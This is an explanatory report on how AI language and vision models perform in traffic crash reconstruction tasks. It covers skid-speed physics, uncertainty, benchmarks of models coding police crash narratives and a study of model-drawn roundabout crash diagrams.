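# Reliability and human oversight of AI in traffic crash reconstruction

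## What crash reconstruction involves and which parts AI is taking on

Crash reconstruction means working out how a road crash happened from physical, recorded and witness evidence. The usual questions are how fast each vehicle was going, where they collided and how long a driver had to react. Courts use the answers to decide guilt or liability, insurers to decide who pays, and road agencies and carmakers to try to prevent future crashes. In 1940 a New York magistrate accepted a calculation of speed from the length of a skid, and reconstructionists (specialists trained in crash physics, who often testify as expert witnesses) still use the same calculation. Researchers have begun to try AI models on parts of the work, mostly reading forms, looking at pictures and sorting records.

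Many of the people who do that reading are not reconstructionists. An invented crash can show who does what. A newer car turns out of a side road into the path of an older car without anti-lock brakes. The driver of the older car brakes hard, the wheels lock, and the car skids 30 m before hitting the side of the newer car.

### At the roadside

Who gathers the evidence depends on the country and on how serious the injuries are. In most of the UK, trained police staff collect it and write the expert report for criminal cases, according to *Forensic collision investigation* (2022), a primer for judges from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. In most other European countries, the police collect the evidence and a qualified engineer analyses it. Specialist investigators may attend only when someone has died or seems likely to die, so if both drivers in the invented crash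 escape serious injury, the whole record may be one patrol officer's photographs and form. Even if a specialist attends, the photographs and survey data can remain unprocessed in a police file when no prosecution follows, which causes problems for anyone who later brings a civil claim.

Evidence at the scene includes skid marks, scratches in the road, debris, damage to the cars and the positions where they came to rest. Rain and traffic soon remove some of this. Skid marks from locked wheels are getting rarer because anti-lock brakes, now compulsory on new cars in the EU, leave much fainter marks or none. Investigators photograph what they find and draw a scale plan. An electronic surveying instrument can locate a point to within about 20 mm, though the Royal Society notes that a simple measuring wheel is often good enough.

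Long before AI, drawing software could add unmeasured details to a plan. A surveyor in a hurry may record the path of a broken white line but not each dash, and the software fills in the dashes at regular intervals. Debris that lies next to a dash in the photograph may then appear next to a gap in the plan.

### The police report and its readers

The officer also fills in a standard form. *Automating Crash Diagram Generation Using Vision-Language Models* (Lu, Zhen and Yang, 2026) uses New York's version, the MV-104A, as its source material. Three parts of such a form matter most for reconstruction. The narrative is the officer's free-text account. The damage codes are numbers identifying the part of each vehicle that was hit, here the front of the older car and the side of the turning one. The sketch shows the layout and the vehicles' paths. Other boxes cover details such as weather and road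 surface.

None of this evidence is wholly reliable. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research from several countries on misreporting and internal contradictions in official reports, including findings that alcohol went unmentioned in 30% to 50% of fatal or serious-injury crashes in some US states. Witnesses can also forget details or see the crash from a bad angle.

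Several people then use the same form for different purposes, normally without doing any physics. A coder at a police or road agency turns it into fixed database categories, such as crash type or road surface. A safety analyst may draw a clean diagram of the crash so that engineers can see whether the same collision keeps happening at the same junction. Each diagram takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Lu and colleagues. Commercial and public software can draw one automatically, but only from coded data, so a person must first interpret the narrative, the damage codes and the sketch. An insurer's claims adjuster reads the report alongside photographs and the drivers' statements to decide how to divide the fault.

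### The recorder, the skid and the opinion

A reconstructionist takes on a crash if it is serious enough or enough money is at stake. One of the first things they look for is an event data recorder (EDR), a device in the vehicle that stores data for the last seconds before a crash, typically five to ten according to Xu and colleagues. Depending on the model, the file may include speed, braking, seat-belt use, and the direction and severity of the impact, which give delta-v, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the impact. Downloading the file requires a special tool and a trained operator, and some manufacturers reserve the equipment for their own agents.

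EDR data looks more conclusive than it is. An EDR usually calculates speed from wheel rotation, so a car sliding on locked wheels can be moving much faster than its recorder indicates. A sensor also has to trigger the recording. The Royal Society gives the example of a car that hits a pedestrian and then a tree. The recorder may have started only at the tree, when the speed could be quite different. In the invented crash, only the newer, turning car has a recorder. Its data can show what that car did and how hard the impact was, but the older car's approach speed has to come from other evidence, most obviously the 30 m of tire marks on the road.

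The reasoning is short. A car of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². If it skids to rest over a distance d, friction has removed all of that energy, and the energy friction removes is μmgd, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal and cancelling the mass gives

v = √(2μgd)

A vehicle that skids 30 m to rest would have started the skid at about 68 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.6, about 73 km/h with 0.7 and about 78 km/h with 0.8. Even if the skid marks are measured perfectly, uncertainty about friction alone leaves a 10 km/h range in the estimated speed.

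How wide that range must be depends on the case. The Royal Society says friction varies only a little on dry roads unless the surface is fresh, but much more on wet or damp roads. A test skid at the scene in a similar car narrows the range considerably. The length of the mark still tends to understate the speed slightly, because brakes take some tenths of a second to reach full force and a car can lose a few miles per hour before its tyres leave a visible mark.

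The older car was still moving when it hit something. Suppose other evidence puts its speed at impact at 40 km/h. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the investigator adds the squares of the two speeds and takes the square root: √(73² + 40²), or about 83 km/h. Across the same range of friction, the estimate ranges from about 79 to 88 km/h. Adding the speeds directly would wrongly give 113 km/h.

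The 40 km/h has to be calculated separately, most often from conservation of momentum. Given the two masses, the directions of approach, and the speeds and directions just after impact, the reconstructionist can usually solve for the speeds just before it. This works well for two cars of similar weight meeting at an angle. It becomes unreliable when one vehicle is much heavier than the other, because tiny changes in the inputs then greatly change the lighter one's calculated speed. It is also unreliable when the cars meet almost in line, and if they meet exactly in line, the two speeds cannot be determined from momentum alone.

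In *Computing Methods in the Analysis of Road Accident Reconstruction Uncertainty*, Guzek and Lozia (2020) distinguish measured inputs, which carry measurement error, from values the expert assumes because nobody could measure them or because measuring them would cost too much. A full simulation program may need several hundred inputs, and an expert takes many of them from technical documents, the literature or experience. The driver's reaction time is nearly always an assumption. The model itself also simplifies what happened.

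Experts can carry this uncertainty through to the result in several ways. The simplest of the seven methods that Guzek and Lozia compare is to calculate with the lowest and highest friction, as above. A Monte Carlo calculation instead draws the inputs at random many times and shows how the results spread. Both methods require knowing how much each input varies. Bartlett, Wright and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Evaluating the Uncertainty in Various Measurement Tasks Common to Accident Reconstruction* for tape and roller-wheel measurements, skid marks, friction, and estimates of crush damage from photographs. The Netherlands Forensic Institute also gives Dutch courts probabilities for the speeds before impact. Kager, Kryven and colleagues explain in *Statistical Modelling of Pre-Impact Velocities in Car Crashes* that this requires assuming how likely each speed was before anyone looked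 at the evidence. They propose a significance test that doesn't need this assumption, but they try it only on a toy model.

The last step is a written opinion. The reconstructionist compares the calculations with the resting positions, the damage and the witness statements, much as the UNC School of Government's *Accident Reconstruction*, an American legal guide, describes. Courts have rules on whether to admit the opinion, and the judge or jury still decides the facts. British police investigators have traditionally reported the minimum speed their figures allow, to give the suspect the benefit of the doubt, but they are now moving towards best estimates. Civil cases usually call for the most likely speed. Where the limit is 80 km/h, the same driver's speed might be reported as "at least 79", which does not establish speeding, or "probably about 83", which suggests it.

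Opposing lawyers challenge the inputs to a reconstruction. In *Crash Reconstruction Puzzler*, Kwasnoski (2003) advises prosecutors to respond with a sensitivity analysis, which changes the disputed input to see how much the result changes. For a vehicle that skids to rest, the calculated speed often changes less than a jury might expect. Because speed depends on the square root of friction, reducing the friction value by 5% lowers the speed by only about 2.5%.

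### How far human experts differ

The fair standard for AI is how much two competent reconstructionists typically disagree about the same crash, but little published evidence gives a figure.

*Competencies of Road accident experts*, by Lazarenko and Wach, describes an exercise that tested 13 experts from 12 countries on one fictitious case. The experts worked from a police report, a sketch with brake marks and a simulation file, and the organisers supplied the speeds. The organisers wanted to know whether speeding counts as a cause of the crash when the other driver has failed to give way. This is close to the question in the invented crash, and physics alone does not answer it.

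Spek, in *Collaborative study on the estimation of EES-values*, reports another exercise, which had known right answers. In two rounds in the Netherlands, 25 and then 49 participants estimated the energy equivalent speed of cars damaged in unpublished crash tests. This is roughly how fast a car would have to hit a solid barrier to end up equally deformed. Each participant gave a best guess and a range, then learned the true value before the next case, so that overconfident people could widen their ranges. Both conference abstracts describe the design but give no figure for the spread of answers.

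The Kyiv Scientific Research Institute of Forensic Expertise says its staff made no errors in a three-stage European test on estimating pre-crash speed, in which participants had to revise their estimates as new information arrived. This result is self-reported, and the institute's account does not show how other laboratories did.

Real cases can go less smoothly. *How to reconstruct a motorcycle accident using a combination of numerical simulation* concerns a fatal early-morning collision in which several experts arrived at inconsistent speeds. The experts used different methods and different evidence. Some worked from the original CCTV recordings, and others from a screen recording with a lower frame rate. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts may therefore come from differences in the copies of the footage they used.

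The one firm figure for people with less training comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave 39 difficult crashes to research analysts without reconstruction training. Each crash had several EDR records that could be confused with one another. The analysts got 36 of the 39 right (92.31%). Two researchers had annotated the cases independently and then agreed on the reference answers, so the figure measures agreement with those researchers. It does not measure how trained reconstructionists would have performed.

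### Four tasks for AI models

Researchers are now trying AI on four separate pieces of this work.

| Task | What the model receives | What it should return | Who does it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding reports | The narrative, sometimes the whole form | Database categories | Coders |
| Drawing diagrams | The report and a plan of the junction | A picture showing paths, point of impact and labels | Safety analysts |
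| Inferring the pre-crash sequence | Narrative, scene diagram and EDR records | Which vehicle struck which, and which EDR record belongs to the first impact | Analysts and reconstructionists |
| Measuring motion | Video, photographs or scene scans | Speeds, distances and positions | Reconstructionists and video specialists |

AI models are used before the physics calculations, to establish what the evidence is: which code fits a sentence, which lane the car was in, or how many metres it covered between two video frames. Tokyo's police, for example, plan to use AI for work of the last kind. Ordinary software has handled the physics, including the skid formula, for decades. An error in establishing the evidence enters the calculation as an input, so correct arithmetic will not remove it.

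The tasks also differ in how much a mistake matters. Miscoding the road surface in one of 100,000 reports barely changes a statistic, but the same error in a prosecution could change the assumed friction and therefore the calculated speed.

### How a model gets from a form to an answer

A large language model (LLM) takes in and produces text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images, and some VLMs produce them. Given a scanned police form and a question, a typical VLM divides the image into small patches and converts each patch, along with the words of the question, into lists of numbers. The network combines these numbers, using patterns learned from enormous amounts of text and pictures, and computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next. It adds one and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Models that produce images use related methods.

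Lu and colleagues give their models the scanned report, a standard image of the roundabout where the crashes happened and written instructions that include how to read the damage codes. The models then generate a new image, which should show each vehicle's path, the point of impact and a box summarising the crash. They need not work as an analyst does, checking the code for vehicle 1 against the form and then placing the car on the plan.

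A language model writes by producing a likely continuation of the text so far, which is most of the reason it can write fluent text that the record does not support. These models are useful because the likely continuation in a crash report is very often true. But if the officer left the lane blank, or a scanned 3 could be an 8, the model can still supply a plausible lane or digit, worded as confidently as everything else. No step compares the finished sentence with the officer's form unless someone builds in a separate check.

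Researchers call this hallucination. Xu and colleagues think it is partly inherent in how such models generate text, and more frequent when the instructions give too little context or too few limits. They cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which people found unsupported content in 1.47% of sentences. At that rate, a 50-sentence report would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one such error, assuming errors occur independently.

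They also cite a test closer to the problem of a flawed police form. Researchers inserted one made-up detail into otherwise realistic case descriptions, and several models repeated it or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs. Better instructions lowered the rate, but not to zero. Neither study used crash reports, so the percentages may not carry over, but an officer who accidentally swaps vehicle 1 and vehicle 2 halfway through a narrative introduces the same kind of false detail.

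## Turning written crash reports into database codes

AI models are fairly easy to test on crash coding because road agencies hold millions of reports that people have coded into database categories. Published scores range from very poor to nearly perfect. Much of the variation comes from differences in the tasks each team set and what it counted as a correct answer.

### From a report to a row of codes

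A coder works from a codebook, which lists the fields and the values each one may take. Suppose that in the invented crash the officer wrote: "Vehicle 2 turned left out of the side road in front of Vehicle 1. Vehicle 1 braked, skidded and hit the driver's side of Vehicle 2." A coder can use those two sentences to enter an angle collision at a junction, with no pedestrian or cyclist. They contain nothing about daylight, the road surface or roadworks, so the coder looks for those in the boxes the officer ticked elsewhere on the form.

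Assigning some codes takes several decisions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for advanced analysis of crash narratives* (Wang and Carlino, 2025), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes the procedure in the US Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), a federal programme that investigates a national sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. For each vehicle, a technician picks a broad category, such as two vehicles going the same way on the same road, then a configuration within it, such as rear-end, and finally one of 97 crash types. The technician relies on the police report, inspections of the scene and the vehicles, and interviews. A fixed rule then derives another field, the manner of collision, from the crash type and two other entries. A model that receives only the narrative has much less information than the technician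 whose code it is supposed to match.

Officers can also misread codebooks. Kentucky's form has a box for a "secondary collision", meaning a separate crash that an earlier one caused, but officers often tick it for a second impact within the same crash (Zhang and Chen, 2025, *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models*). Checking the codes by hand is slow. Seven students in Kentucky compared the narratives of 8,000 crashes with 20 coded fields, taking about three minutes per crash. At that pace, checking one year of the state's roughly 150,000 crashes would take 7,500 hours.

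### The Arkansas benchmark

*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested whether six LLMs could reproduce official codes from the narrative alone. The study used 5,587 narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas from 2015 to 2025 and the state's coded records for the same years. The two files shared no crash number, so the researchers matched them by date, road name and reported times within five minutes of each other. That left 4,194 crashes with usable codes in six fields, or 25,164 values to compare.

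The fields were crash manner (head-on, angle, single-vehicle and so on), non-motorist relation (whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved), intersection type, work-zone relation, road surface and light. Every model received the same instructions, without worked examples, to treat each narrative separately, use only what the officer had stated or strongly supported, and return the code 999 when it could not determine the answer.

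The researchers also scored some very simple baseline systems. One always picks the most common category in each field. Another searches for keywords, coding "head-on" as a front-to-front crash and "T-bone" as an angle crash. If it finds no keyword, it returns 999 for light and surface and the most common category for every other field. The researchers wrote these rules before looking at the models' results and describe them as "deliberately crude".

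Four measures are needed to read the results. Agreement is the share of all values that match the official code. A 999 counts as a mismatch unless the official value is also Unknown, which happens in only 50 of the 25,164. Coverage is the share of values for which a system gives a specific code instead of abstaining, and selective agreement is the share of those specific codes that match. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

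κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each category. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In Arkansas, 55.3% of the crashes happened in daylight, so a system that always answers "daylight" is right 55.3% of the time. Its kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance is also 55.3%.

| System | Agreement | Kappa | Coverage | Selective agreement | Specific codes that disagree, as a share of all values |
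|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest category | 0.765 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.235 |
| Keyword rules | 0.571 | 0.264 | 0.672 | about 0.85 | about 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.385 | 0.275 | 0.432 | 0.887 | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.378 | 0.266 | 0.428 | 0.879 | 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.328 | 0.881 | 0.039 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.280 | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.939 | 0.018 |
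| Claude Fable 5 | 0.280 | 0.237 | 0.294 | 0.945 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.251 | 0.898 | 0.026 |

(For the two baselines, the last two columns follow from their agreement and coverage.)

Every model has lower raw agreement than both baselines. The best model barely beats the keyword rules on kappa, which removes the credit for guessing the most common category. The keyword rules score slightly higher than every model on macro-averaged F1, which weights rare and common categories equally, at 0.226 against 0.211 for GPT-5.5 High. Bharati and colleagues conclude that their results do not support any claim that the models add value over conventional text processing on this task.

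That is a fair reading of the agreement scores, but those scores treat a blank and a wrong entry as the same failure. GPT-5.5 High gave a specific code for 43.2% of values, and 88.7% of those codes matched. The share of all values on which it gave a code that contradicted the official one is therefore

0.432 × (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.049

or about 1,230 values out of 25,164. Its total mismatch rate was 61.5%, so more than nine-tenths of its "failures" were abstentions. The keyword rules filled in more of the database but put roughly twice as many contradictory codes into it. An agency that minds wrong entries more than empty ones might prefer Claude Fable 5, which comes near the bottom on agreement and has the fewest contradictory codes of all. Even that comparison is loose, because each model answered a different set of values, and a model that answers only the easy ones will look more accurate.

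### Why the models left so much blank

The average also hides very large differences between fields.

| Field | Model agreement, lowest to highest | Share of crashes in the commonest category | Share of crashes on which all six models abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-motorist relation | 0.582–0.975 | 0.871 | 0.000 |
| Crash manner | 0.534–0.788 | 0.545 | 0.012 |
| Intersection type | 0.005–0.443 | 0.802 | 0.413 |
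| Work-zone relation | 0.002–0.092 | 0.979 | 0.819 |
| Road surface | 0.008–0.014 | 0.839 | 0.955 |
| Light condition | 0.005–0.006 | 0.553 | 0.995 |

The best models clearly beat guessing in the first two fields but rarely gave an answer in the last three. The tiny agreement on light comes almost entirely from 19 crashes that both the models and the official database list as Unknown.

The models may well have been right to abstain on light conditions. The narratives averaged 35 words, and an officer who has already ticked a box for darkness has little reason to repeat it. Bharati and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because nobody recorded which facts each narrative contained. They also did not have a person code the same narratives without the rest of the form, which would have shown how much of the low score was due to the models and how much to the task.

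The work-zone field has a different problem, which is that officers rarely write that there were no roadworks. The official record still has "no" for these crashes, as it does for 97.9% of the full set. A model that follows the instruction to use only what the officer stated or strongly supported returns 999 and is marked wrong. The keyword rules are marked correct because they code a missing mention as "no". Adding a line to the prompt that allowed the models to do the same would probably have changed the work-zone result more than switching models. It would not have helped with light, where the most common answer is right only a little over half the time.

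The same pattern explains why the six models agreed so often. They gave identical answers on light in 99.5% of crashes, but practically all of those answers were abstentions, coded 999. Anyone using agreement between models as a check would need to remove these shared abstentions first. Agreement was more informative for crash manner, where all six models gave the same specific code in about 45% of crashes, and that code contradicted the official one in only 1.7% of all crashes.

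When the models did assign a crash manner, some of their mistakes would matter to a reconstructionist, because momentum calculations are much less reliable for near head-on crashes. GPT-5.5 High coded 18.0% of the official angle crashes as front-to-front, and 9.2% of the front-to-front crashes as angle. Bharati and colleagues suspect that many narratives don't fully describe how the vehicles approached each other. Longer narratives had slightly lower odds of agreement, perhaps because they describe more complicated crashes.

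The way the researchers ran the models may also have lowered the scores. They uploaded each year's narratives as a single file, about 500 at a time, to the companies' consumer websites, and ran each file once on default settings. Nobody knows whether the models would have done better with one narrative at a time, or how much the answers would change on a second run. Automatic checks confirmed that every crash number came back exactly once with permitted codes, but they would not catch a code that belonged to the neighbouring narrative.

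The official database is also an imperfect benchmark. The same officer may have written the narrative and filled in the boxes, which could raise agreement, while errors in the database or in matching the two files would lower it. Matching errors seem unlikely to explain much, because no model's agreement changed by as much as 0.4 percentage points when Bharati and colleagues kept only the 2,850 crashes whose reported times were identical in both files.

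They do not think the results justify letting these models fill in a crash database, but they consider non-motorist relation and crash manner reasonable candidates for a small pilot with human review.

### Fuller narratives and narrower questions

The Chalmers thesis reports much higher scores, but it uses CISS narratives, which suit the task better. Crash investigators write these narratives, which average 356 characters, or perhaps 60 words, and usually describe each vehicle's movements through the crash in order.

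Wang and Carlino began with the direction in which each vehicle was travelling, which the narratives often state outright. They labelled 1,000 narratives by hand and tested three small LLMs with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen3 8B, prompted to reason step by step, got 91.5% of vehicles right, and every vehicle right in 89.5% of crashes. Mistral 7B, asked for the answer directly, got 68.0% of vehicles right. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), older and much smaller language models of the BERT family reached about 95% to 96% on a subset of the same crashes. Only one person labelled each narrative, so the thesis has no measure of how often two people would have disagreed.

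The manner of collision usually has to be inferred. Wang and Carlino fine-tuned several models on about 3,000 crashes from 2020 and tested them on 2,000 from 2021. A Llama model with three billion parameters reached 95.1% accuracy, and one with eight billion reached 96.1%. GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model that they did not fine-tune, reached 90.9%. These results fit the Arkansas finding that narratives can support coding of crash manner. However, accuracy somewhat overstates the models' performance, since the smaller Llama's macro-averaged F1 was only 0.779, which suggests weaker results on rare categories.

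The comparison with GPT-4o may not be quite fair. The published prompt includes a rule to classify any collision at or near an intersection as an angle crash. Applied literally, that rule would classify a rear-end collision at a red light as an angle crash. GPT-4o had only the rule to work from, without the thousands of examples from which a fine-tuned model could learn the exceptions.

The third task was to identify each vehicle's crash type, and scores dropped. Wang and Carlino supplied the correct configuration in advance, which cut the choice from 97 types to at most 14. The eight-billion-parameter Llama still got only 77.3% right in two-vehicle crashes, and GPT-4o got 64.3%. Two-vehicle crashes were generally the hardest group for the fine-tuned models. The narrative alternates between the two vehicles, and their types often differ, whereas many vehicles in a pile-up share the same type.

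Other researchers ask a single yes-or-no question, which makes silence much easier to handle. Zhang and Chen asked whether a Kentucky crash was secondary, using 1,771 narratives from 2022 that analysts had already reviewed. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged crashes that really are secondary) with recall (the share of secondary crashes that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

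RoBERTa, a small model of the BERT family fine-tuned on data from earlier years, scored 0.90. Llama3 70B, which was only prompted, scored 0.86. A traditional statistical method based on word counts scored only 0.66. That makes sense because words such as "accident" appear in most crash narratives, and the coder needs to know whether an earlier crash caused this one. The results also show that a model that flags crashes readily can produce many false positives. Gemma3 27B found 94% of the secondary crashes, but 170 of the 581 crashes it flagged were not secondary.

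Several teams use models to audit existing codes. The model extracts one fact from the report, software compares it with the official field, and a person can review the mismatches. In *AI for Data Quality Auditing*, Jaradat, Acharya and colleagues flagged mismatches in the work-zone field, which the Arkansas models left almost empty. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the narrative and other coded attributes of the crash. Since the model also received coded data, its success doesn't show that the narrative alone would be enough.

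Researchers often use the same approach to look for alcohol involvement, because officers sometimes describe a drunk driver without ticking the box. In *A large language model framework to uncover underreporting in traffic crashes*, Arteaga and Park searched 500 Massachusetts crash reports for alcohol involvement that the coded data had missed. They compared three older models, ChatGPT, Flan-UL2 and Llama-2, and tested how the wording of the question and the randomness settings affected accuracy. In *Unlocking Insights Addressing Alcohol Inference Mismatch through Database-Narrative Alignment*, Bhagat, Kandiboina and colleagues (2025) ran a BERT model over 371,062 Iowa crash records and found 2,767 mismatches, though a mismatch alone does not show whether the officer or the model was wrong.

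### Newer models against human readers

Changing the reference that models are scored against can reverse their ranking. *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025) reports that the narrative classifiers with the highest technical accuracy often agreed least with human experts, while LLMs were less accurate but agreed more with the experts. A better test of how well models read crash narratives would compare them with people who had read the same text.

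In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) ran such a test in Texas, using newer models than the Arkansas study. Three coders with graduate training in transport safety labelled 400 narratives on 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep or a tyre had failed. The coders recorded what the officer had written, not what had probably happened, and did not see the official codes or the models' answers. This gave 2,416 usable judgments. The models received the same definitions as the coders.

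Claude Fable 5.1 scored an F1 of 0.967, with precision of 0.959 and recall of 0.976. GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 0.885, with slightly higher precision (0.970), but it missed nearly a fifth of what the coders found. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from fixed options and returns probabilities instead of writing text, had an F1 of 0.908. It is cheap enough to use on a whole state's records, at about 15 cents per thousand narratives, compared with an estimated $7.95 for a mid-priced LLM.

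These scores are not directly comparable with the Arkansas ones. The Texas definitions counted "not mentioned" as "no", so a narrative that omitted a detail still had a correct answer. The accuracy test left out light and road surface, the two fields on which the Arkansas narratives gave the least information. Rafe and Das also dropped the few judgments on which the coders disagreed or were unsure, which removed some of the hardest cases. If every dropped judgment counted as an error, Jev's F1 would fall from 0.908 to 0.875.

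Rafe and Das also measured how much checking against the official codes distorts the results. On the nine questions where they could compare Jev with both the coders and the official database, kappa was always lower against the database, by a median of 0.26. For drug involvement, it was 0.48 against the database and 0.96 against the coders, so the same answers could look mediocre or excellent depending on the reference. Some of the contradictory codes in Arkansas, though not the abstentions, may likewise be faithful readings of the narrative.

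Seat belts show why kappa is worth the trouble. Jev and the official field agreed on 98.0% of 150,000 crashes. Unbelted occupants are so rare in both that chance alone would give 97.8%, and

κ = (0.9799 − 0.9776) / (1 − 0.9776) ≈ 0.10

The coders also found Jev weak here. In the human-labelled sample, weighted to match the wider set of narratives, Jev was right only 29% of the time when it flagged someone as unbelted.

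In Texas, keyword rules worked well for details that officers describe with a small, predictable vocabulary, but fell behind for those they describe in many ways. For loss of grip on a wet road, keywords found 36% of the crashes with a matching official code, and Jev found 80%. Jev's precision against those codes was lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.85 for keywords, although some of its apparent false alarms will be facts the official field left out. Every method tested had difficulty identifying wrong-way driving, and the better of the two LLMs reached an F1 of only 0.77.

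Small changes in a definition can matter as much as the choice of model. Jev initially counted police chases as aggressive driving. Rafe and Das added a sentence to exclude them and reran the same 2,000 narratives. Among the 13 that mentioned a pursuit, the number flagged as aggressive driving fell from four to one, while answers to the other questions barely changed.

An agency that wants to find missing codes needs to know how often a person confirms a fact that the model found and the database lacks. In Texas, coders confirmed 90% of these flags for phone use, 71% for alcohol and 15% for missing seat belts. Reviewing the phone flags would therefore mostly recover facts that officers had written down, while reviewing the seat-belt flags would mostly mean rejecting the model's errors.

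## Drawing crash diagrams from police reports

A model that codes a crash report can leave a field blank when the answer is unclear from the narrative. Leaving out a detail is harder in a diagram, because each vehicle must be drawn in a specific position. The model must work out which road each vehicle came from, which lane it was in and which parts of the vehicles collided, then place all of this correctly on a plan. In the most direct test so far, AI models produced tidy, well-labelled diagrams that usually showed the impact in the wrong place.

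### Seventy-nine roundabout crashes

For that test, Lu and colleagues at the University of Georgia used 79 police reports of crashes at multilane roundabouts in Malta, New York. The plan they gave the models shows four approaches and two circulating lanes. Spiral markings, added later, guide drivers from the inner lane to their exit, but so abruptly that they confuse some drivers. The researchers kept only reports with a detailed narrative, each vehicle's direction, clear damage codes and a sketch by the officer. They say narratives are often fragmentary, so the sample was easier than everyday work in that respect.

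They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-source Janus-4o. Each model received the scanned report, the plan and a written prompt in three parts. The first part explained which road lies in which direction and what the diagram must contain. The second listed what to extract from the report, including the type of collision, each vehicle's entry and exit, and the two damage codes. It included a key to the codes, which run clockwise around the car from 1 (left front corner) to 12, with 13 for the top. The third part described the picture to draw. The prompt had at least one mistake, since it mentioned nine standard collision types but listed eight.

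Experts in crash analysis scored every diagram on ten yes-or-no measures, using the officer's own diagram as the reference and giving no partial credit. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Janus-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision type | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Vehicle 1 labelled | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle 2 labelled | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Crash in the right part of the roundabout | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
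| Exact point of impact | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Vehicle 1 damage code read correctly | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Vehicle 1 damage drawn to match the code | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Vehicle 2 damage code read correctly | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Vehicle 2 damage drawn to match the code | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Clarity and proportion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Sum of the ten rows | 5.96 | 4.68 | 3.47 |
| Total as published | 6.29 | 5.28 | 3.64 |

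GPT-4o, the best of the three models, got the collision type right in 95% of its diagrams and drew a clear picture in 91%. It put the crash in the right part of the roundabout in only 42% and marked the exact point of impact in 16% (about 13 of 79 diagrams). It got the damage codes right a little under half the time. Because the experts graded the finished diagrams, a wrong code could mean that the model misread the form or that it read the form correctly but drew the wrong digit.

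The total score makes the diagrams look better because three of the ten measures reward labels and tidiness. Janus-4o earned 2.98 of its 3.47 points from those three. Without them, GPT-4o scores 3.16 out of 7, Gemini 1.84 and Janus-4o 0.49. The one Janus-4o diagram that Lu and colleagues discuss in detail has no recognisable roundabout, and both cars sit on the central island. Yet Janus-4o scored 0.98 on clarity, a measure that was supposed to cover the roundabout's layout. Either that diagram was one of very few failures, or the experts gave marks for neatness alone.

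The published totals also don't follow from the table. The ten rows add up to 5.96, 4.68 and 3.47, which differ from the published totals by 0.17 to 0.60. Rounding can't explain differences that large, though they don't change the ranking. The paper's standard deviations look wrong too. It lists most of GPT-4o's as 0.18 or less, but a yes-or-no score that averages 0.42 must have a standard deviation of about √(0.42 × 0.58) = 0.49. With 79 diagrams, the 42% therefore has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way, so GPT-4o and Gemini were effectively level on locating the crash.

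None of the table's ten measures directly scores each vehicle's path or lane, which an engineer would want to know and which the prompt asked for. Lu and colleagues credit GPT-4o's diagrams with precise lane positions and directions of travel, but they judged this by looking at the pictures. They also do not say whether they hid the officer's sketch when they scanned the reports. If they left it in, the models received the reference drawing as input and still put most of the crashes in the wrong place.

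These errors matter even when nobody relies on any single diagram, because engineers look for patterns across many of them. If more than half of the diagrams show the crash in the wrong part of the roundabout, a real cluster may disappear, or a false one may appear at an entry where the model places too many crashes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the method can serve only as decision support and is not ready for fully automated engineering work. They call human oversight essential, particularly where a diagram has operational or legal consequences.

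### How much newer models have improved

The models were already old when the journal version of the paper came out in March 2026. The version of GPT-4o it names dates from May 2024. OpenAI did not release GPT-4o's own image generator until 2025, and the paper does not explain how the earlier version produced its pictures. Nobody seems to have repeated the roundabout test with newer models, so the evidence about current models comes from more general tests of reading and drawing images.

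The best models are now very good at reading but still not dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest measure requires a model to answer all four correctly four times. On the groups that test vision, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 90.2% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%.

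Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest cause, at 31%, was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and reading a crash sketch consists mostly of judging these. Visual errors were so common partly because 58% of the questions included an image. An AI model sorted the errors, although a second model found nearly the same share of visual errors. In 16% of the failures, the error involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by another. Objects often overlap in crash sketches too, because two cars that collide are usually drawn touching.

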